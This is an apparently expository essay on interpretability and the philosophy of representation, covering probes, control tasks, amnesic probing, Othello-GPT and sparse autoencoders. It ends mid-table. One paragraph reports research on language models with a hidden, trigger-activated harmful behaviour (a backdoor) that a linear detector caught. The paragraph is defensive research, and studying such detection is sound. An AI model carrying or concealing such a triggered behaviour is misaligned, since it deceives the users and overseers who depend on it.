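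Most importantly for ontology, researchers have to supply the world model, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The probe can reject a proposed set of states, but researchers can find which states a network uses instead only by testing further proposals, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves. For the orbits, they tested Newton's states but not a version based on Kepler's ellipses. Ellipses were enough to predict every orbit in the training data because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The transformer may have no coherent model of orbits, or it may have one without forces.

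Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, so the failure does not show that networks in general cannot find the law. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture, so it started with part of the ontology and learned the rest.

### From small networks to large ones

The skull networks are tiny, and the orbit transformer is small by current standards and was trained only on orbits. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on text that states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues tested three from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, the test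 covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since appeared.

Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural evidence of fracture in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. A single procedure for addition should not depend on what is being added. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it had acquired one general procedure or enough separate ones to cover the cases that people try.

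More recent evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning. They also cite studies that found simple, regular arrangements of activations in language models for days of the week, colours and counting. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in a fractured way. This is reasonable but untested, and testing it would require better measures of fracture.

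GPT-3's mistake about the chickens also does not show that it resembles the skull network trained by gradient descent, which makes no mistakes. GPT-3's error appeared in its output, where an ordinary test could catch it. If large models do resemble the skull network, their behaviour on familiar tasks will not show this, and the examples that Kumar and colleagues collected from language models are evidence of a more ordinary problem.

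### New tasks and identical behaviour

The inductive bias probe is itself a performance test, because it gives a model new tasks and compares the outputs without examining weights or activations. The orbit result is therefore evidence against narrow benchmarks more than against behavioural evaluation in general. The network's failure at forces was not apparent from its score for predicting positions, but testing it on forces revealed the problem. The whole experiment is compatible with the view that every harmful fault shows up in performance on some task.

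The skull pair is harder to accommodate under Gruber's definition, which ties commitment to observable actions. The two networks match on every input within the frame, so the definition gives them the same commitments. A behaviourist could have both networks draw beyond the edge of the picture, where nothing in training made them agree. They might well differ there, but the task never included that region.

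A better reply is to count learning as behaviour, as Vafa and colleagues do by treating a model as something that takes in data and returns predictions. One could train both skull networks to draw an open mouth and see which learned faster. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations similarly, noting that two representations can be equivalent on observed data yet behave differently when someone intervenes. The weight sweeps make it likely that the evolved network would adapt more easily, but they don't prove it, because a researcher alters one weight by hand in a sweep, whereas gradient descent alters all the weights together.

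If the evolved network did learn faster, the internal difference would matter in practice, and a performance test could detect it, although a test of the finished picture could not. If it did not, a strict instrumentalist could dismiss the difference as irrelevant to the networks' purpose. The two would still work differently, because the evolved network draws both halves of the skull with the same machinery and has a part that corresponds to the mouth, while no one has been able to find either feature in the other network. If a model's commitments are whatever it must treat as distinct to work as it does, then these two networks have different commitments, and we cannot detect that difference from the skull they draw.

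## When an internal state represents something, and what probing shows

A neuron's activations correlate with many things at once, and philosophers have long asked what makes a state represent one of them rather than another. The question applies even to the evolved skull network, where it is natural to say that the network represents the mouth because it has neurons that outline the mouth and a weight that opens and closes it. In machine learning, the standard tool for finding such correlations is the probe, a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from a model's activations. How much a successful probe shows depends on what is required for a state to represent something.

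### Dogs, and horses in poor light

Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The simplest theory of its content is that it represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this theory must fail. A dog causes the state through reflected light and a pattern on the retina, and nothing in that chain singles out the dog as the thing represented. A deeper problem is that the theory can't account for mistakes. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, we want to say the viewer has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and the viewer has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

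Measuring the correlation more exactly does not help. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a state R reduces uncertainty about a property Z:

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before R is known, and H(Z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose Z is whether a photograph shows a dog, and half of the photographs in a collection do. H(Z) is then 1 bit, and a state that responds to every dog and nothing else carries the full bit. If the state also responds to a few dimly lit horses, it carries less than 1 bit about whether a photograph shows a dog, but it leaves no uncertainty about whether the photograph shows "a dog or one of those horses". A theory that assigns a state whichever content it correlates with best would therefore always assign the disjunction.

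The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that content depends on function. On this view, a state represents what it is supposed to indicate, which depends on its history. For example, a state that benefited our ancestors by helping them deal with dogs represents dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, Dretske also held that a state can carry the information that something is a dog only if that thing is a dog. If representing were just carrying information, misrepresentation would be impossible, which gave him a further reason to look beyond information.

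The classical theories require an evolutionary history, which a language model lacks. Donald Davidson had already raised the difficulty by imagining "Swampman", an exact physical duplicate of a human being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, so on the classical theories his states represent nothing, although they work just as ours do. Nicholas Shea's theory allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. On this theory, Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures. Training could give a network's states content in the same way.

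This helps only to a limited extent, because training can fix a state's function only as precisely as the training data do. When the network is trained on the photographs of frogs by ponds, a state that responds to ponds lowers the loss just as much as one that responds to frogs. If the network later labels a newt by a pond as a frog, its training history does not determine whether the state misrepresented the newt or correctly represented the pond.

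### Harding's and Yetman's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into three conditions that researchers can test on a language model. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, in principle, to misrepresent it.

One of Harding's examples is an imagined mistake by BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be true, some of BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, BERT's answers must depend on that information, and in this case the activations must misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. The third condition is needed because researchers want to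 explain a model's failures as well as its successes.

The second condition is the hardest to test. Researchers can delete information about parts of speech and see whether the model's answers get worse, but they don't know how the later layers read that information. Harding therefore requires a deletion that defeats every probe that might plausibly read the information the way the later layers do. The deletion should also leave other properties as easy to read as before. If it also damaged information about singular and plural, worse answers would show little about parts of speech.

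*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The last two conditions exclude many correlations that play no part in the system's behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing drivers do with the map depends on that information.

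Yetman disagrees with Harding on two main points. Harding holds that a model represents a property relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should explain how a driver gets from any point in the city to any other, not only how she made one trip. Yetman also drops Harding's condition about misrepresentation, arguing that accuracy and success don't always go together. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for beliefs, also finds the condition redundant for its purposes.

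Yetman's examples show that a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain what a system does. There is still a reason to require that a representation can be wrong. If a state that responds to dogs and to horses in dim light could never be wrong, it would represent dogs-or-dim-horses rather than dogs. Yetman leaves open how a state gets its particular content, so a state could meet all four conditions without our knowing whether it represents frogs or ponds.

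### A driver without a map

Yetman argues that behaviour alone can never establish that a system uses representations. For example, suppose a driver collects her children from a school she has never driven to from where she is. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every possible route, or turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to work. If she fails, she may still have a good map, since roadworks could have closed every road to the school.

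The same doubt applies to language models, because any finite set of inputs and outputs could come from a look-up table that pairs each input with a stored answer. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13, so correct answers to unfamiliar questions can at least count against a particular table. Yetman cites a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, which paired each code with the wrong name but preserved the relations between colours, and the model scored 36 per cent. When they scrambled the pairs at random, it scored 13 per cent. A grasp of how colours relate to one another would explain these results in a way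 that a table of memorised pairs would not.

Much of the evidence here came from behavioural tests. A defender of Gruber's behavioural definition could also point out that Maha's right turns wouldn't work in the next town, and that trying every route would take far longer than using a map. Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the range of conditions we care about. Behaviour is therefore still informative, but the argument gives researchers a reason to look inside the model as well.

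### Models that represent only as a whole

A model might also represent its subject even if none of its parts represent anything. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine learning models used in science with toy models such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two groups on a chequerboard and let individuals move if too few of their neighbours were from their own group. Even weak preferences produced a segregated board. The model has no rents, no cost of moving and no institutional racism, so it hardly resembles a city. Yet it supports the true conclusion that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation.

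On the interpretive view of representation, which Sullivan applies to machine learning, a model represents something if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about that thing. A colour negative of a portrait shows the wrong colours, but anyone who knows how to invert them can learn as much about the sitter from it as from the print. Similarly, a well-known skin cancer classifier resizes its pictures to 299 by 299 pixels and treats them as arrays of numbers, which makes the data less like a mole but no less informative about one. The network can represent moles even if some of its internal parts represent nothing, provided that facts about the whole network, such as which visual features most influenced a decision, translate into claims about moles.

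Timo Freiesleben, co-author of *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, and other colleagues distinguish models whose parts stand for parts of the world, as the m in Newton's law stands for a mass, from models that represent only as a whole. For example, the two skull networks represent the skull equally well as a whole, since they draw the same picture, but only the evolved one has a part that stands for the mouth.

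Scientists who need only the network as a whole can therefore learn from it without settling what its neurons represent. Sullivan adds that most such models show only how something could possibly work until evidence from outside the model connects them to the world. The translation key also adds commitments, because whoever supplies it decides whether the classifier's output refers to melanoma or to the diagnoses that doctors recorded.

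### How a probe works

Probing is a way to look for parts that represent something. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, it flourished between 2016 and 2019, mainly as a way to study grammar in language models. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a property, such as part of speech, and label many examples with it.
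2. They run the sentences through the network without changing its weights, and record the activations h at one layer for each word.
3. They train a probe to predict the label from h. A linear probe calculates softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are adjustable numbers and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.
4. They test the probe on held-out words and compare its accuracy with that of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the commonest label.

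A successful probe is good evidence for Harding's first condition. The probe's expected loss, in bits, cannot be lower than H(Z|h), the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the activations are known. So if the labels have 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the property.

Information in this sense is very easy for a layer to contain. If the layer preserves the whole sentence in some form, a powerful enough probe can work out anything that follows from the sentence. By that standard, a photograph of a page of text encodes the part of speech of every word on it. The probe may have learned the task itself, using activations that only record which words were present. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier survey, found that researchers had interpreted good probe results in different ways,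 including as evidence of a representation's quality and of how easily information can be extracted from it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to estimate how much of the work a probe does itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard collection of English sentences. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English grammar helps with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

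selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real grammar task. But the large one does nearly as well on the nonsense task, so its accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder.

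ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors, so a score in the high nineties does not show that a layer has learned grammar.

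*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that worked by prompting the model scored about 94 per cent on parts of speech and 74 per cent on the control task, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels.

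*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to accuracy that measures how much effort it takes to extract a property, rather than whether a probe can extract it. The measure is the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short when the property is easy to extract, and a complicated probe makes it longer.

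Neither method shows whether the network uses the property. If the property is easy to extract, it is more plausible that the network uses it, but a network can carry information that its later layers don't use.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property and watching what happened to the model's predictions. They first trained a linear probe. In the simplest case, the probe reads the property along a single direction w in the space of activations, and the researchers remove whatever part of the activations h lies along it:

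h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Every input now has the same value along w, so that probe can no longer tell the inputs apart. Another probe might still find the property in a different direction, so the researchers trained a new one on what was left and removed its direction too. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

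They applied the method to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction: before → after (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 → 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 → 61.9 | 89.7 |
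| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 → 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 → 94.2 | 93.8 |

Part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing it lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode (always guessing the more common answer would have scored only 59.3 per cent), but removing it did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation, across the six properties they tested, between how well a probe could decode a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

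The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, despite the large effect. The researchers removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

In these tests BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 per cent. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT made some use of phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues also suspect that BERT uses them in earlier layers. According to Barez and colleagues, unchanged behaviour never proves that a property is unused, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

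Researchers can also replace a property instead of deleting it. They run the model on one input with the property and one without, then copy the part of the first run's activations that the probe reads into the second run. If the output changes as expected, the copied part carries information that the model uses.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case that combines decoding with intervention, a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation. The network received only lists of moves, each move a symbol for one of 60 squares, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description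 of the board.

After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. On ordinary games, that copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

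They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The figures are the lowest error rates found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Probe with one hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

On the untrained network, which served as a control, the stronger probe did hardly any better than the linear one, so the stronger probe was not computing the board from a record of the moves. Training had made the board much easier to extract. But linear probes did badly even on the trained networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

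Next they changed the activations. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6. Li and colleagues altered the activations step by step, each time in the direction that made the probe more inclined to report a black disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the difference between the probe's output and the board the researchers wanted, and α sets the size of the step. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because later layers also draw on earlier information about the real board and partly undo the change. A black disc on E6 makes different moves legal, and the experiments indicated that the edits could make the network's predictions follow the altered board. In Harding's terms, the researchers had made the network misrepresent the position, and the network used that misrepresentation to predict moves.

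In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes did succeed on the same network when they changed the target to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t = 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc is then

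c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can add them together with any weights it likes, but no weighted sum has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product.

Li and colleagues' error rates fit this explanation. About 47 per cent of the squares held a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes on the trained networks had error rates between 20.4 and 24.3 per cent, depending on the layer.

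"Mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in those terms. Nanda and colleagues could change the network's representation of a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, and the predicted moves changed to match. According to Yetman, they also found that late in the game, when almost every empty square is legal, the network often computes its move before it has computed the board. Even this network's predictions, then, do not always depend on its representation of the board.

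Vafa and colleagues' Othello results do not conflict with any of this, because they concern only how models extrapolate. Later work suggests that the small transformer is not the only model that represents the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching their activations to the board without supervision.

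The experiments don't settle whether the network represents the board or only facts about the moves. The rules of Othello determine the board from the moves, so a state that tracks "my disc on E6" equally tracks a complicated fact about the list of moves. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. The case for saying that this network represents the board is that what the state does can be described much more briefly in terms of the board.

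### Categories that the designer supplies

Anyone who had used linear probes and tried only the labels black and white would have wrongly concluded that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board. The mistake would have come from the labels, which followed the colours a spectator sees. A probe tests only for the categories its designer chose, so if it fails, the network may still represent the same facts in other categories. This is one reason Barez and colleagues advise against treating low accuracy as evidence that a property is absent.

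A successful probe may have found a different property from the intended one that happens to match the labels. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from 2023. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently found a property that matched truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. This is an example of the disjunction problem, because the activations fitted several properties equally well, although the labels named only "truth", until new examples separated them.

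The same applies to the emotion classifier. Researchers could probe its layers for anger and probably succeed, since the network learned from labels that included "angry". They might succeed equally well with a probe for lowered eyebrows. To find out which the network uses, they would need to think of eyebrows as an alternative and then test faces that show anger without lowered eyebrows, or lowered eyebrows without anger. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues more generally that the interpreter's own concepts enter at every stage, from framing the problem to describing the result.

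Researchers still use probes widely, but with more modest aims than in 2019. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat a successful probe as a hypothesis to test with causal experiments, and say that probing alone is not enough to understand a model's mechanism. They cite a 2025 result that gives further reason to avoid complicated probes. If the mapping from activations to concepts is flexible enough, even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

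Researchers still use control tasks but now adapt them to the case at hand. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only how early a state came. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models tested.

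For some purposes, such as warning of harmful behaviour, a probe needs only a reliable correlation, and it does not matter whether the model uses what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt would set off. A simple linear detector, built from contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The detector could stop working if the correlation changed, and its success does not show that the model has a concept of danger.

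Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a probing study report control tasks, keep the probe simple, test whether the model uses the property, examine trends across layers, separate presence from use, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. These standards would prevent many of the errors in older studies, but they apply only after someone has chosen a property to look for, so they would not have led anyone to try "mine" and "yours". Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they wanted to find a network's categories without naming them in advance.

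## Mechanistic interpretability and its own assumptions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a network's computations, can split the network's activations into parts, see which inputs each part responds to, and only then name what they have found. This could turn up categories that nobody would have thought to test, such as "mine" and "yours" in a network that plays Othello. But activations are lists of numbers, which can be split in endless ways, and any rule for choosing among those ways assumes something about what the network's categories are like.

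### Features as directions

Researchers call these parts features. A feature is a property that a network supposedly encodes, usually as a direction in its space of activations. If the direction for "red" is a vector d, the network records redness by adding a multiple of d to its activations, and a later layer can read it by taking their dot product with d. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally encode features this way. Most interpretability papers rely on it, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

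Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when features are rare enough.

For example, a layer with two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

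red = (1, 0), apple = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations for a text are the sum of the directions for whatever features it has. The last three columns show what a later layer would get by taking dot products:

| Text | Activations | Red | Apple | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about a red car | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| English, about a red apple | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
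| French, about a red apple | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer sets negative values to zero, it recovers the first text's features exactly and the second's at half strength, but it gives the same output for the third as for a text with none of the features. These failures matter little if features seldom occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 2 per cent of the texts with a given feature also have another. Larger layers have room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so they can store many more features with less interference.

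### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity, uses a standard design:

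z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations, z is a longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_pre and b_enc are adjustable constants. A common loss function is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength. *Beyond Black Boxes* uses a variant called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the k largest feature strengths for each input.

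The autoencoder learns its features without labels. After training, someone reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. There are usually too many features to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model write the descriptions and then score how well each one predicts where its feature is active.

The loss function still influences which categories emerge. For example, suppose the English text about a red apple has activations (0.5, 0.87), λ is 0.1, and the constants are zero. An autoencoder might have learned separate features for "red" and "apple", or a single feature for "red apple" in the direction (0.5, 0.87).

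| Active features, each at strength 1 | Reconstruction error | Charge for features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Red and apple | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Red apple | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The combined feature has the lowest loss, although the network in this example stored red and apple separately. If red apples are common in the training text and the autoencoder has spare features, training will tend to produce a "red apple" feature. With TopK and k = 2, the last two rows would both have zero loss, so the loss would not favour either set of categories. None of these designs captures Guarino and colleagues' distinction between a kind, such as apple, and a changeable property, such as red, because the autoencoder represents both as directions.

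Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that autoencoders with different random starting weights learn different sets of features. The features found by a single autoencoder are therefore not a complete list of a network's categories.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by intervening on it, much as they did with the properties that probes found in BERT and Othello-GPT. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides a general theory of such tests. It compares a large network to the weather or an economy, in which huge numbers of small variables interact, and sets out to define when a simpler description with fewer variables is accurate. It also warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

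Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suggests that it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, she needs an alignment map, which identifies the part of the activations that corresponds to S. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6, where S should be 9. She then copies the part mapped to S from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

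A state that merely correlated with S would fail this test. But the researcher still had to propose S and decide what kinds of alignment map to consider.

### The shapes each autoencoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) analyses the assumptions built into different autoencoder designs about how a network arranges its concepts. The argument is based on each feature's receptive field, the set of activations for which that feature is active.

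In the standard ReLU design, a feature is active when w·x + b is greater than zero, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a popular alternative, ignores values below a threshold, but its boundary is also flat. Both designs therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate. If the activations for one concept form a small ring around the origin, and those for another form a larger ring around the first, no straight line can separate the two rings, so no single feature of either design can correspond to one of these concepts.

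TopK keeps the features with the highest scores. If we leave out the constants, tripling an activation vector triples every score, so TopK keeps the same features. The choice of features then depends only on the vector's angle, so a point on the small ring activates the same features as the point directly beyond it on the large one. TopK also gives every input the same number of features. If k is 2, that is too few for a concept that varies in four independent ways and one too many for a concept that varies in only one.

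Hindupur and colleagues used small artificial datasets and activations from real models to test autoencoders on concepts whose arrangement did not match a design's assumptions. The designs missed concepts they were not suited to, and changing the design could reveal some concepts and hide others. The researchers then built an autoencoder that allows for curved boundaries and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions. It recovered concepts that the others had missed, but it also relies on assumptions, as any replacement would.

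Concepts can also lie along curves. Studies of language models have found the days of the week arranged in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to represent such a shape. If concepts are directions, an autoencoder captures the circle with a group of features that can combine to give every point on it. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, but their combinations also cover the rest of the plane, and most days of the week will be a mixture of two of them. If concepts are points, the method places landmarks around the circle, perhaps one for each day, and joins those that are close together. An analysis of the same network could therefore find three features or seven, depending on which assumption it makes.

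In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability researchers cannot avoid making assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, they argue, is committed to features being sparse and linear, and choosing TopK or JumpReLU adds a commitment that a feature with a low activation is seldom important. They cite a proof that no method can separate the factors behind unlabelled data without some assumption about their structure. Researchers therefore have to choose assumptions that they have reason to think fit neural networks, or that make the results easier for people to understand. An autoencoder chosen because its results are easier to understand may clearly describe categories that the network does not use.

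These assumptions can at least be tested. Adding directions for "mine" and "yours" to Othello-GPT's activations changed its behaviour in the expected way, which requires those features to be at least roughly linear. But success with some features does not show that all features are linear, and an autoencoder gives no indication of the features it misses.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so its activations make a good control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both random and trained transformers, and used the same automatic method to score descriptions of the features. The scores were similar. A high score therefore does not show that the features are categories the network learned.

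One reason is that random weights do not erase the input. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and multiplying the lists by a random matrix usually keeps them distinct. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active only on the word "frog". The description "the word frog" gets an excellent score because it predicts the direction's activity perfectly. Hewitt and Liang had encountered the same problem when a probe did well on an untrained network.

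Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which presents the result as a flaw in the metrics. A defender of autoencoders can accept this. The "frog" feature correctly describes something in the activations, and a random network may contain many features that are easy to describe. The method could still find more interesting features in a trained network, such as one that responds to sarcasm in many wordings, but an average over all features would hide the difference.

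*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this defence harder by randomising the autoencoder instead of the transformer. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some of the normally learned parts are left at random values, and finds that these versions often do almost as well on standard tests. Because readable descriptions and good scores are possible without the learned features, a defender has to show that those features are better at something.

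### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained networks to compute Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation, which is impossible for a language model.

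A researcher can first find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret what its units do. Or she can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In tests, neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

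A network with two hidden units shows how this happens. It takes two inputs, A and B, and says whether exactly one of them is 1:

| Inputs | h₁ = A + B | h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1) | h₁ − h₂ | Output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
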